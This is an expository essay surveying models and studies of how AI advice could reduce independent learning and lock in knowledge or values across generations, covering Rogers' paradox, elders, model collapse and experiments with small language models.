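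Individuals have little reason to wait for the long-run benefit. In a population where anyone can imitate anyone, handing over the work always prevails because it gives each person better results now. Individual and collective interests also diverge in Rogers' paradox, an older result about copying. Zhong and colleagues found that taking suggestions can prevail if people belong to separate groups and rarely imitate outsiders. Groups that kept their variation eventually did better, and other groups then adopted their habits. In 100 repeated runs, this happened reliably only when more than about 90 per cent of imitation took place within groups. A widely shared AI would make such separation hard to maintain, and the model includes only one general AI system.

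Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that Henrich's model has little direct empirical support and that faster learning with AI might carry a society to a high level before progress stalls. They also don't compare a population that turns over with a fixed one. Everyone learns again at each step, and the equations are the same whether they are new people or the same people trying again.

The model fits values poorly because it assumes that everyone copies the most skilled person. Views about parents can't be ranked by skill, so "slower progress" has no clear meaning for them. The model's assumption about variation may still apply. If AI helps newcomers copy an admired elder's view more exactly, fewer of them will arrive at a different view by mistake, and the founders' views would last longer, as they did in the transmission chains when copying was more accurate.

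### How much young people learn from AI

This matters more if young people learn mainly from AI. Recent surveys show that many of them use it, but not that it is their main source of knowledge, let alone values.

*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes the largest recent survey, a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of those surveyed, 82 per cent said they had used AI to look up information, 68 per cent had asked it for advice and 33 per cent had used it as a companion. Regular use was much less common. In the United States, Canada and Britain, only 20 per cent used AI at least once a day, and nearly half had used it no more than a few times in the past month. Daily use was about 35 per cent in Japan and Italy and almost 40 per cent in Brazil.

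Other surveys give quite different figures. Restless Development's *Work, Study & Leisure in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers young people in countries including India, Kenya, Tanzania and Britain, found that roughly two thirds used AI daily. The difference may be due as much to who answered as to how young people live. Learning was a leading use in that survey and in Digital Wellness Lab's *See what happens when we amplify youth voices*, which covers nearly 2,850 teenagers in Brazil, France and the United States. These findings support the models' premise better for knowledge than for values.

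A typical newcomer seems to hear from friends and strangers as well as from AI, although software often chooses which strangers they see. Three in ten American teenagers use chatbots daily, according to Digital Watch's *Three in ten US teens now use AI chatbots every day*, but three quarters use YouTube daily, according to a Pew Research Center survey reported in The Star's *Survey* (2025). In the Gallup study, 72 per cent said they scrolled through short posts and videos, and about 93 per cent had at least one strong friendship in person.

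"Advice" can mean many things. For example, someone who asks an AI how to tell her mother that she is moving abroad may already have decided what she owes her mother. Narrower survey questions produce lower numbers. *AI as a secret confidant* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 20 per cent of American adults under 30 used chatbots for emotional support or advice, compared with 10 per cent of all adults. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* reports that 19.2 per cent of American adolescents did so when sad, nervous or stressed.

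A smaller group may be more open to influence. According to Crossmap News' *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (2026), over a third of adolescents and young adults in an 11-country survey had an AI companion, and most of those found it easier to confide in than some friends or relatives. Most adolescents who took their troubles to chatbots did not tell their parents, according to HealthDay, so their parents could not offer a second opinion on the advice.

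None of these figures measures where a value came from. A survey would have to record young people's beliefs before and after they began using AI, and compare them with the beliefs of similar people who used it less. Even then, people who already doubted their parents' views might be more likely to consult a chatbot. Experiments avoid this problem, and Acemoglu and colleagues cite one by Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in which writing with an opinionated language model affected people's own views. But a shift during a writing task may fade, whereas a value acquired in adolescence may last for decades.

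AI can matter even if newcomers learn mainly from people. If a fifth of the town's newcomers adopt the majority view because the AI reports it, and the rest each copy a random resident, the minority shrinks by half about every 170 years, compared with every 35 if all newcomers follow the AI. Random copying favours neither side on average, so the AI's influence determines which view tends to spread.

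The long-run result depends on the ratio of newcomers who follow the AI to those who choose by coin toss. If 20 per cent follow the AI, 2 per cent toss a coin and the rest copy residents, the minority settles at about 5 per cent of the town. If the coin-toss group is 20 per cent instead, the minority settles at 25 per cent. Without the AI, it would average half the town in either case. The surveys count the young people who consult AI but not those who form a view of their own, so the ratio can't be calculated from them.

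## Newcomers who learn mainly from elders

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, each cohort is gone before the next one arrives, so nobody meets an elder. But a 20-year-old in the town has neighbours of 40, 60 and 80, many of whom formed their views on the duty to parents before the AI existed. Overlapping generations might protect a population, because elders could keep passing down what they know even if young people stopped finding things out.

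### A grandmother in the equation

In *Your LLM needs a grandmother* (2026), the literary scholar Hollis Robbins argues that adding elders would change the model's central result. Her example comes from the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, whose work links the long human lifespan to women who live past childbearing age and help provide for the young. About a third of adult women are past that age even in hunter-gatherer societies with high death rates.

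People in the model study for their own benefit, but Robbins's grandmother works for the people who depend on her. A senior doctor might likewise work for the sake of apprentices or a reputation. AI advice doesn't weaken these motives, so elders would keep adding to general knowledge after the young had stopped.

In the model's equation, this means adding a constant elder input, *s*, to what each cohort contributes:

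1/*X*ₜ₊₁ = 1/(*X*ₜ + *A*ₜ + *s*) + *d*.

As before, *X* is the stock of general knowledge, *A* is what the young contribute, and *d* is the uncertainty that a changing world adds. Suppose the AI is so accurate that the young contribute nothing, and that *d* is 1, which prevents the stock from exceeding 1. The stock then settles at

*X* = ½ [√(*s*² + 4*s*/*d*) − *s*].

With an elder input of 0.01, the stock ends each period at about 0.095. The elders raise it to 0.105, and changes in the world bring it back down. The last column of the table gives the chance that someone relying on this stock judges a general question well enough by the model's standard.

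| Elder input per period | Stock without any effort from the young | Chance of judging well enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 per cent |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 14 per cent |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 24 per cent |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 40 per cent |
| 1 | 0.62 | 57 per cent |
| Unlimited | 1 | 68 per cent |

Robbins is therefore right that zero is no longer a resting point. She also points out that Acemoglu and colleagues had already shown this for knowledge that AI systems generate themselves, which enters the equation in the same way as elder input. Even a small elder input sustains a surprisingly large stock, because the stock depends roughly on the square root of the input. Cutting a small input to a hundredth of its size cuts the stock only to about a tenth.

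But a society can keep some knowledge and still lose most of it. With an elder input of 0.01, a knowledge stock of 0.6 falls to 0.28 within two periods if the young stop contributing. If people's effort responds sharply to its rewards, a society whose stock has fallen to 0.095 may stay there even after giving up its AI. It recovers only if the elders keep the stock high enough for young people to start rebuilding it.

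Acemoglu and colleagues propose limiting AI advice. Robbins would instead pay senior practitioners in medicine, law, engineering and education to audit the output of AI systems over many years, and would give them the authority to turn the failures they find into new standards and training data. Her proposal raises *s* in the equation without making the AI less accurate.

### Where the next elders come from

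Elder input can stay constant only if suitable new elders replace those who die. Somebody who was 25 when ChatGPT came out in 2022 will be 85 in 2082. By then, nearly all of the town's elders will have spent their whole working lives with AI.

Robbins's argument explains why those elders might still want to help, but not how they would come to know anything worth passing on. She describes the grandmother's contribution as the product of decades of independent judgement, which people would lack if their AI had settled every difficult case for them.

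If elders can pass on only what they worked out when they were young, their input shrinks as the effort of earlier cohorts shrinks, and zero becomes a steady state again. The condition for collapse stays the same even if elders repeat their youthful effort or multiply it by a fixed factor, because their input still falls to zero at the same rate. Overlapping generations would delay the loss by about a working lifetime.

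Reality probably lies between these extremes, because some young people will still work things out on their own. If each generation of elders contributed half as much as the last, the resting level in the example would fall from 0.095 to 0.068 and then to 0.049. Compulsory training, such as the minimum years of medical training that Acemoglu and colleagues mention, could stop the decline by producing the next generation of elders.

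### Learning at an expert's side

Young people may also have fewer chances to work with knowledgeable elders. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models this for tacit knowledge, the practical skill that an expert can't fully put into words. In the model, everyone lives for two periods, first as a novice and then as an expert. Novices do routine work for an expert and acquire exactly that expert's skill.

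In Ide's numerical example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices on average. There are as many novices as experts, so only the most skilled 59 per cent of experts can find enough of them. The rest stay idle and teach nobody, so skill rises from one generation to the next. If machines then take over some of the routine work and each expert needs only 1.2 novices, the top 83 per cent of experts take novices. Every novice still has a job and a teacher, but more of them learn from less skilled experts.

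Ide shows that long-run output grows in each period by a factor of

(novices per expert)^θ,

where θ measures how common exceptionally skilled experts are. With θ at 0.5, automation lowers growth from 30 per cent per period to about 10 per cent. Output first jumps by 68 per cent, because machines are more productive and more experts can work. By the third period after the change, it has slipped just below what it would have been without the new machines, and the gap then widens.

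Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they can offer only their labour. They can't borrow against the skill they would gain, because a lender couldn't seize it, and their wages can't fall below zero. Leading experts therefore have too little reason to keep places open for them. The effect reverses if AI lets those experts oversee many more projects, because they may then take on more novices in total. It also reverses if new technology creates enough new work for novices.

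Early evidence on jobs partly supports the pessimistic case. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), cited by Ide, found that firms adopting generative AI cut junior employment by 9 per cent relative to other firms, while senior employment held steady. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found little effect on earnings in Denmark. None of this evidence covers displaced juniors' next jobs, so nobody yet knows whether they end up with worse teachers.

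Everyone agrees on which of Ide's experts is the most skilled, but people don't agree in this way about values. Still, they pick up professional values in the same workplaces where they learn skills. A young carer in the town who works beside an experienced one learns how to lift a frail man and also when to leave him alone. If software took over the junior carer's tasks, she might have to learn both from the software.

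### When older people know better

Overlap between generations makes little difference by itself. In *The interplay between age structure and cultural transmission*, a simulation study from 2023, newcomers copy a random member of a mixed-age population, and the mix of traditions ends up much the same as in a standard model where everybody dies at once and a new generation takes over. Restricting whom newcomers copy has more effect. *Inferring individual-level processes from population-level patterns in cultural evolution* found that, where there was much potential for change, cultures were more uniform when people copied only older non-parents than when they copied parents, peers or anyone at all. Learning only from elders can therefore reduce cultural variety even without AI.

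Learning from elders may still be a good rule if elders know more. Deffner and McElreath (2022), in *When does selection favor learning from the old*, worked out when they do. In their model, young people try to acquire whatever behaviour suits current conditions, and adults keep what they learned. Conditions change with probability *u* in each time step, which makes all existing behaviour useless. Older people are more likely to have learned under conditions that no longer hold. But people with the right behaviour survive better, so those who reach old age are more likely to have it, an effect the paper calls "demographic filtering".

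If the population grows slowly, older people are better adapted than younger ones when

*p* < 1 − *u*/(1 − σ),

where *p* is the chance that a young person acquires the right behaviour and σ is the survival rate without it divided by the survival rate with it. Suppose 93 per cent of people with the right behaviour survive each step, and 85 per cent of the others. If conditions change once in 100 steps on average, older people know better as long as fewer than 88 per cent of the young learn the right thing. If conditions change once in 20 steps, the figure is 42 per cent. If they change once in ten, older people never know better.

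Filtering lets turnover improve the behaviour that newcomers can copy, because the ill-informed die sooner. Turnover didn't have this effect in the town, where people left at random. In one comparison, young people who relied on their own inquiry found the right behaviour half the time, and in populations of only such people, the share with the right behaviour never rose far above half. Populations that also copied their elders improved until almost everyone had the right behaviour, although they took longer to recover after conditions changed.

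A view about what children owe their parents probably has little effect on how long its holder lives. If it makes no difference to survival, σ is 1 and the condition fails at every rate of change. Age then only raises the risk that the view is out of date, to the extent that a moral view can be.

Deffner and McElreath also let a preference for copying the old or the young evolve. A strong preference for the old evolved when three in ten attempts to copy failed. It did not evolve when copying was perfect, because nearly everybody already had the right behaviour in the conditions that would favour such a preference. A preference for the young evolved when conditions changed often, though not so often that copying was pointless. If AI speeds up social change, newcomers may have good practical reasons to ignore the elders Robbins relies on.

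A long life can also encourage people to find things out for themselves. Using an earlier model, Deffner and McElreath (2020) found in *The importance of life history and population regulation* that long-lived organisms evolve to rely less on copying, because they have more time to benefit from what they learn and conditions are more likely to change while they are alive. Fogarty, Creanza and Feldman (2019) point out in *The life history of learning* that most models give each person one way of learning for life, whereas real people change how much they learn from parents, peers and other elders as they age.

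### How openness wears off

Elders can pass on an attitude to learning along with what they have learned. *Cultural evolution developing its own rules* (Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru, 2006) models people who copy traits from each other, including the willingness to copy. The modelled populations quickly became conservative, because a person who picks up the habit of ignoring others then has no chance to lose it.

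Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009), in *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism*, describe a simple model of this. People start out open to learning but unable to influence anyone, and can learn to be influential, closed-minded or both. If each person has about 100 lifetime encounters and half of the possible transfers succeed, 46 per cent of the population ends up influential and closed-minded, and only 4 per cent influential and open. Newcomers therefore learn mostly from closed-minded people, who no longer learn from others.

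Openness can survive if becoming influential takes a long time. In a second model, people are more likely to copy those with many features they like, and newcomers have to collect such features before anyone will copy them. Newcomers who close their minds too early never collect enough. With ten features to learn, the population stayed open when attempts to copy a feature succeeded a quarter of the time. When half succeeded, newcomers picked up their elders' closed-mindedness along with their other features and soon stopped copying. With 50 features, openness survived even when copying was very efficient.

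The model contains no AI, but it suggests that an AI tutor would remove newcomers' reason to stay open for long if it quickly taught them everything they needed to impress others. A society with more to learn would be less vulnerable to this effect.

Elders can also speed up change. In related simulations where newborns know nothing and are open to everyone, shortening lives speeds up change only to a point. If people die too young, many new ideas are lost before anyone copies them, so the population has fewer ideas to recombine. Change is fastest when open-minded young people live alongside older ones who have had time to accumulate traditions. In the town, an elder who remembers the old arguments against the duty can pass them on to a newcomer who might develop them further.

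### A machine's strategy without the machine

Elders may pass on what people knew before AI, but they can also preserve what people learned from it. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, with 1,155 participants in 30 populations. Each population had five generations of eight players. In half of them, machines took three places in the first generation, and all later players were human.

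Players made ten moves through a network of points, and each move won or lost a fixed amount. The obvious strategy was to take the best reward at every move, which could earn up to 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A better strategy was to accept three losses of 50 points to reach seven rewards of 400, for a total of up to 2,650. The machines were small neural networks that had learned the better strategy by trial and error in about five minutes of training.

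From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five randomly chosen members of the previous generation and picked one to learn from. Players knew some candidates might be machines, but not which ones. For each of four networks, they watched their teacher solve it, repeated the solution, and then tried the network themselves. They then solved four new networks for the next generation to learn from. Their pay depended partly on how well their own learners did.

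Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations found the better strategy, and four others learned it from that player. In the mixed populations, 90 per cent of the second generation chose a machine as their teacher. By the last generation, three generations after anyone had last learned directly from a machine, nine of the 15 mixed populations still had the strategy and six had lost it.

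Many players seem to have understood what they were doing. After watching their teachers, about 40 per cent of learners in the mixed populations wrote that one should accept losses on purpose, compared with 2 per cent in the all-human populations. Every network was new to them, so they couldn't have memorized a route.

Every player in the last generation of the mixed populations also descended from a machine, meaning that their teacher's teacher's teacher had learned from one. None of the 75 humans in the first generation had descendants in the last. This was also true in the six populations that lost the strategy, so descent shows whom people chose to learn from but not whether they kept the strategy. The mixed populations' lead also shrank, from about 405 points in the second generation to 229 in the last, though both estimates are uncertain. Brinkmann and colleagues describe the nine populations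 that kept the discovery as preserving it "permanently", but five generations are too few to establish that.

The experiment shows that an AI's influence can continue after the AI is removed. People who had learned from the machines became the elders of the next generation, and newcomers who never saw a machine played as the machines had.

### Would an arbitrary value last as long?

The machines' strategy was better than the alternative, and everyone could see the scores. A value may lack these advantages. Brinkmann and colleagues examined how much they mattered in a simulation with three strategies of increasing worth. Simulated machines were 1,000 times as likely as humans to discover the best one. When learners chose the best scorer among five candidates as their teacher, the machines' discovery spread and lasted if it was hard for humans to find and reasonably easy to copy. Adding machines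 had no such effect when learners picked a teacher at random.

For example, suppose 40 per cent of those who learn from a user of the strategy acquire it, and nobody rediscovers it. With random teachers, a strategy that starts with three users in eight falls to about 1 per cent of the population after four handovers. If learners instead pick the best of five candidate teachers, it levels off at about 36 per cent in a large population. Each user of a rare strategy is a candidate for five learners on average, so the strategy survives if more than one in five of them acquire it. In a group of only eight, it can still die out by chance.

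The town publishes no scores for views on parents, but newcomers may choose elders who are visibly successful at something else and copy their values too. Acerbi and colleagues include this in their second model and compare it to copying a pop star's clothes because you like the music. A woman who organizes her father's care well with the AI's help may attract imitators who also adopt her opinion of what daughters owe their parents. She may have got that opinion from the same AI. An arbitrary value could then spread because the people who hold it happen to have a useful skill.

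A yes-or-no view is also much easier to copy than a strategy that begins with deliberate losses, and accurate copying can make up for the lack of a visible advantage. Suppose every newcomer to the town accepts the AI's majority answer for 35 years, which cuts the share of doubters from 40 to 20 per cent. If the developer then shuts the AI down and newcomers go back to copying a random resident, the share of doubters stays at 20 per cent on average. The elders whom the AI persuaded pass its influence on, and after another century most of the people passing it on will never have used the AI.

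The town's doubters would recover only if newcomers, like those in the dark room, had some judgement of their own to add.

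## Newcomers who find out for themselves

In the copying models, two newcomers who make up their own minds per complete turnover of the population are enough to keep a town from near-unanimity in the very long run. The models fix the number of such newcomers in advance, but real people choose whether to learn firsthand. Doing so, for example by nursing a grandmother through a winter, takes far more effort than asking an AI what most people think. If AI makes copying easier, fewer newcomers may find out for themselves.

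### Why copying spreads until it stops paying

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary animal, the snerdwump, to analyse the choice between copying and exploring. Some snerdwumps find out what works by trial and error, which takes time and exposes them to danger. Others copy a random member of the previous generation. The environment sometimes changes, so a copier may pick up a behaviour that no longer works.

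Suppose the town's newcomers face a factual question, such as which local services will help a frail parent. A right answer is worth 1 and finding it out costs 0.3, so an explorer always ends up with 0.7. Copying is free, but the right answer has a 5 per cent chance of changing in each generation. A copier is right only if the person they copied was right and the answer hasn't changed since. If *h* is the share of people who explore and *u* is the chance of a change, the probability that a copier is right settles at

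(1 − *u*)*h* / [1 − (1 − *u*)(1 − *h*)].

| Share who explore | Explorer's payoff | Copier's payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 100 per cent | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 50 per cent | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 37 per cent | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 12 per cent | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 per cent | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The first copiers do very well because nearly everyone they could copy has just found out the answer. Copying therefore spreads, and copiers increasingly copy other copiers, whose answers may be many generations old. Copying stops spreading when only 12 per cent of people explore. Everyone then gets 0.70, the same as if copying were impossible. This is Rogers' paradox, in which people adopt copying because it gives them an advantage but end up no better off. The town would do best with about 37 per cent exploring, but at that point any explorer could gain by becoming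 a copier.

In Rogers's version, natural selection changes the shares of explorers and copiers, because successful animals leave more offspring who learn as they did. The result would be the same if nobody died and people switched to whichever way of learning worked better. It requires only that explorers do equally well whatever others do, while copiers do worse as copying spreads.

The balance between copiers and explorers depends on how much exploring reduces an individual's payoff and how fast the environment changes. In the online tutorial *Model 18*'s version, explorers find the right answer only half the time. Copiers made up about 83 per cent of the population at the default settings, and about 56 per cent when exploring reduced payoff by half as much. When the environment never changed, copiers took over almost completely, and the only explorers left were those that arose by random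 mutation. Copying raised the average payoff in that case, but almost no one was left who would have noticed a change.

Widespread copying also makes it hard for a population to keep up with a changing environment. Rogers calculates that when nine in ten snerdwumps copy, their behaviour can have a correlation of 0.9 with the environment only if the environment changes, on average, no more than once in 162 generations, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

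Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, simulated a population spread over space and found that copying can become established even when it leaves the average individual worse off than an explorer.

### A thousand learners and one AI

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) added an AI to an open population of 1,000 in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*. The right behaviour has a 1 per cent chance of changing at each step. People who have the right behaviour have a 93 per cent chance of surviving the step, and the others have an 85 per cent chance. Newcomers replace the dead and inherit a survivor's way of learning, with a 0.5 per cent chance of switching to another, so turnover determines how many people explore.

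An explorer succeeds 66 per cent of the time. After a 5 per cent deduction for exploring and a further deduction for the survival rate, a population of explorers scores 0.58 on the paper's measure of how well a society understands its world. Free copying from other people doesn't change this score, as Rogers would predict.

The AI updates at every step to match the average of the whole population, so its answers are right as often as people are. Asking it carries no penalty. In simulations of 200,000 steps, the long-run score was still 0.58, even when Collins and colleagues made human teachers less reliable than the AI or attached a larger penalty to learning from them. The AI pools what people know but adds nothing to it, and people keep giving up exploration until its answers are worth no more than their own inquiries.

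The researchers also tried making the AI unavailable whenever its answers were likely to be worse than exploring. People relied on it much less, but the score didn't change. A warning about when to use AI may therefore help the person who heeds it without making society wiser.

Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical social learning*, proposed that people copy first and explore only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always beats pure copying and typically beats pure exploring. Once common, it resists replacement by either unless copying is very inaccurate, copying takes much more effort than exploring, or the environment is highly variable.

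In the AI version, a person explores if the AI's answer fails, so they end up wrong only if both attempts fail. The paper's formulas imply a score of about 0.89 at the default settings. The improvement is smaller in a world that changes quickly. Critical learners do better than a mixture of copiers and explorers because any of them can explore, so the whole population starts looking for the new answer as soon as the world changes.

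The AI could also find things out for itself. If it did so reliably and using few resources, the population's understanding improved substantially, even when people accepted its answers without checking. If it explored often but badly, the population's understanding got worse unless people checked its answers.

### When asking weakens the ability to explore

People who always ask an AI may get worse at finding things out for themselves. Collins and colleagues model this by multiplying a person's chance of exploring successfully by 0.9 each time they learn from the AI, so seven uses cut it by about half. When the AI was the only available teacher, the population's understanding fell below what critical learners otherwise achieved. When people could also learn from one another, though this took more effort, they gradually moved to human teachers and understanding stayed high. Phasing out the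 AI also let a population recover.

Turnover helps if newcomers arrive with their abilities intact. The average time between changes is 100 steps, and someone who has asked the AI at every step for that long has less than a one in 50,000 chance of finding a new answer unaided. A closed population of 1,000 such people would probably stay wrong. But if 7 per cent of people die at each step and newcomers start at full ability, average ability levels off at about 43 per cent. These figures follow from the paper's settings, but Collins and colleagues did not use those settings to compare open and closed populations.

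The proviso is hard to meet, because a child who has asked an AI for help since learning to read may never acquire the ability that the model gives every newcomer. The 10 per cent loss per use is also an assumption, so the model can show that turnover might repair lost skills but not how much it would in practice.

### Who writes what the AI learns from

The AI in that simulation observes what people currently do. Real language models learn from text, some of which people have copied from earlier models. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) adds this to Rogers' model. Some people find out each fact they need for themselves, while others ask the AI. Both groups write down what they believe, and the next AI learns from what they write. People then switch to whichever method leaves them better off.

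If finding out for oneself reduces a person's payoff by 0.3, the AI's accuracy settles at 0.7, which is one minus that reduction. People stop exploring when the AI is more accurate than this, so its training text fills with old answers, and they resume exploring when it is less accurate, which improves the text. A better design can't raise long-run accuracy in this model, because people would respond by exploring less. In the simulation, people gained when the AI first arrived, while most of them still explored, but the average payoff then fell back to 0.70, so an early gain is poor evidence that the gain will last.

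If the chance of change is 5 per cent per model release, about 12 per cent of new text must come from fresh inquiry to keep the AI at that accuracy. The required share rises if the AI copies imperfectly or reports only the majority answer.

| How the AI passes on answers | Chance that a fact changes | Fresh text needed |
|---|---|---|
| As often as they appear in its training text | 5 per cent | 12 per cent |
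| The same, but losing a tenth of what it copies | 5 per cent | 29 per cent |
| The same, but losing a tenth of what it copies | 0 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Only the majority answer | 5 per cent | 32 per cent |

The third row shows that even in a world that never changes, someone must keep exploring to replace what is lost in copying. The last row comes from a simulation with nine statements about each fact. When a fact changes, the AI keeps giving the old answer until statements of the new answer outnumber statements of the old one. Similarly, when an AI reported the majority view of the town's values, many more explorers were needed to shift its answer.

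Text that the AI writes directly increases the share of people who must explore. That share rises from 12 per cent to about 18 per cent if the AI's text makes up 30 per cent of the total, and to about 31 per cent if it makes up 60 per cent. If the AI writes more than 88 per cent of the text, it is no longer worth asking.

The paradox is strict only if exploring has the same cost for everyone. Le also models a case where the cost varies evenly between 0 and 0.6 across people and AI writes 30 per cent of the text. About a third of people, those with the lowest costs, then keep exploring. The AI's accuracy settles at 0.81, and the average payoff is 0.84 instead of 0.70. The gain goes to those with the highest costs. In the town, a home nurse learns about frailty through her work and writes about it. The AI learns from her writing, which benefits a neighbour who has never cared for anyone.

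Low-cost checking helps even when costs are equal. Suppose people can test the AI's answer at a cost of 0.05 and explore only if it is wrong. The average payoff then rises from 0.70 to 0.93. This result is stable because more checking makes the AI more accurate, which makes checking less worthwhile, and less checking has the opposite effect. But if people write all the training text, about 68 per cent of them must check the AI's answers to sustain this level. Checking must also cost less than 0.21 here, or people do no better than by exploring from the start.

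Other assumptions lead to a worse outcome than Rogers' paradox. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) describes a model in which people work in pairs and share the benefit. Each person can do their own part, hand it to an AI or do nothing, and the AI's work gets worse as more people use it. In the model, AI lowers the average payoff whenever a task was worth doing without it and some people still do it themselves afterwards. With the paper's example settings, half the population ends up using AI and the average payoff falls from 2.5 to 2.25. Everyone ends up worse off because poor AI work also lowers the partner's payoff, which the person using AI doesn't take into account.

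Habits can extend the damage. Baumann and colleagues also consider people who use the same method for two tasks, one where AI helps and one where it harms. The more time they spend on the first, the more they use AI for the second. A newcomer who lets an AI write her routine letters might come to let it decide what she owes her father, although the model is about shared work, not values.

### Successive models in a changing world

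Le also ran experiments on how successive AI models retain facts. The test world had 2,000 fictional people, each living in one of 50 cities, and some changed cities between model generations. At each generation, Le trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on a mixture of up-to-date text and text from the previous model.

In some lineages, every generation started again from the original pretrained model, like a newcomer who knows the language but has never heard of anyone in town. In others, each generation kept its predecessor's weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The table shows results with 30 per cent fresh text, averaged over generations six to ten.

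| People who move per generation | Fresh start: correct | Fresh start: outdated | Inherited weights: correct | Inherited weights: outdated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 per cent | 19 per cent | 0 per cent | 65 per cent | 0 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 20 per cent | 2 per cent | 55 per cent | 5 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 15 per cent | 5 per cent | 40 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 12 per cent | 8 per cent | 28 per cent | 21 per cent |

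Inherited weights clearly keep outdated facts, but they also keep true ones. At every rate of change, models that inherited weights gave more correct answers than models that started afresh. The ratio of outdated to correct answers was roughly the same for both. Starting afresh didn't remove old errors, because the new models learned them from the previous model's text. A lineage trained only on fresh text got between 52 and 55 per cent right at every rate. Models with inherited weights did better than that when nobody moved, but much worse when 20 per cent of people did.

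Inheriting weights wasn't always an advantage. In a further experiment on abstracts of recent research papers, models that inherited them kept getting worse at predicting rare words, while those that started afresh levelled off.

Fresh text also has to pass any filter the developer applies. Le trained OPT-125m on its own output for ten generations, keeping half the text each time. Keeping a random half preserved 57 per cent of the rare words, but keeping the half the model rated most probable preserved only 5 per cent. A filter for typical text could therefore remove an explorer's unusual opinion before the next model learns from it.

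These models are tiny by current standards, and most settings had only three to five runs. Nobody has yet tested on real users Le's predictions about how people choose between asking and exploring.

### What could correct a value

All these models rely heavily on there being a right answer. Explorers benefit from finding it, and people can use it to tell when a copy has failed and to check the AI. Rogers warned that his model is probably a poor guide to social behaviour. The success of a social behaviour usually depends on what the neighbours do, whereas a farming technique works or fails regardless. Collins and colleagues have a related worry about their "single collective world model", since human societies are diverse and any average represents some cultures better than others.

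There is no such agreed answer on whether people have a duty to take in a frail parent. A newcomer might explore the question by living by the duty for a while, questioning the reasons for it, or seeing how people elsewhere manage without it. Each could change the newcomer's mind, but some resemble a test more than others.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should permit different "experiments of living", so that people could prove the worth of a way of life in practice. Critical social learning fits this idea well, because a newcomer can adopt the town's view of the duty, live by it and drop it if she finds it unbearable. She doesn't need a standard that everyone agrees on.

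Suppose that 10 per cent of newcomers who start out affirming the duty come to reject it through experience, and that 30 per cent of those who start out rejecting it come to accept it. If newcomers first copy a random resident, the town settles at 75 per cent affirming, regardless of how many residents affirmed the duty at the start. If they first adopt the majority view from a shared AI, a town that starts with an affirming majority settles at 90 per cent affirming. One that starts with a rejecting majority settles at 70 per cent rejecting, even though newcomers who start out rejecting the duty are three times as likely to change their minds. Experience can change the majority view only if more than half of the newcomers who adopt it from the AI later turn against it.

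Experience may also favour whatever the town already does. If everyone takes in their parents, nobody has much reason to open a nursing home, so a daughter who refuses the duty will see it turn out badly. The philosopher J. L. Mackie argued in *Ethics* (1977) that people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the other way round. If so, living by a value may be a poor test of it, because living by it can itself produce approval.

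Changed circumstances are a more dependable source of pressure on values than individual curiosity, because they don't depend on anyone deciding to explore. In the personal-AI model of Tomašev and colleagues, this pressure comes from the changing social environment, which pulls users towards values that suit new conditions. In the town, smaller families might leave one daughter to care for two parents and four grandparents, and she would notice the strain whatever the AI had taught her. But the strain shows only that the old arrangement has become hard to keep up. The town could respond by dropping the duty, sharing it among neighbours or taxing everyone to pay for carers, and the size of families doesn't determine which of these is right.

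In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Peter Singer argues that once people have to justify their conduct to others, reasoning can lead them to conclusions they never intended, such as concern for strangers. A newcomer might ask why the duty falls on daughters and not on sons. If the elders can't give a reason they would accept in any other case, she has found an inconsistency without appealing to any moral fact outside the town's own beliefs. But the town can remove the inconsistency either by extending the duty to sons or by releasing daughters from it.

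The psychologist Jonathan Haidt (2001) doubts that private reasoning often works like this. He argues that people usually reach moral judgements by intuition and look for reasons afterwards, though he allows that other people's arguments can change their intuitions. If he is right, a newcomer needs someone to disagree with. An AI could take that role, but if one shared AI gives the whole town the same arguments, a mistake in them will mislead everyone in the same direction.

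In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), Mill also described contact between dissimilar people as one of the main sources of progress. Collins and colleagues see a modern version of this in AI that summarizes many people's views, because it could let users learn from people they would never otherwise meet. Contact with other cultures can bring back a view that the town has lost, but it can't show that the foreign view is better. It also works only while other cultures remain different. If every town consulted the same AI, travellers would find fewer differing views to bring home.

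### If nothing corrects a value

Even if explorers' moral conclusions were no better than a coin toss, they could still keep dissent alive, as coin-tossers do in the copying models. A town could escape lock-in this way without any reason to think its new values were better than its old ones.

In Rogers' model, exploring becomes worthwhile again when copied answers go out of date, which maintains the supply of explorers. This mechanism fails for a value that nothing can show to be out of date. Such a value corresponds to a rate of change of zero, so the equilibrium share of explorers is also zero, however little effort exploring takes. Exploring becomes even less attractive if neighbours punish dissent. The remaining explorers would be people who enjoy such questions, or who have to face them because, for example, a parent falls ill. Their number would depend on schooling, law and custom,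 and would not recover automatically if it fell too low.

More explorers would not necessarily lead the town to a better view either. *Dynamical system model predicts when social learners impair collective performance* (2021) presents a model in which an option can prevail regardless of its merit once the share of social learners passes a critical level. Below that level, people who judge for themselves can steer a group towards the better option, but only if they can recognize it, which coin-tossing explorers can't.

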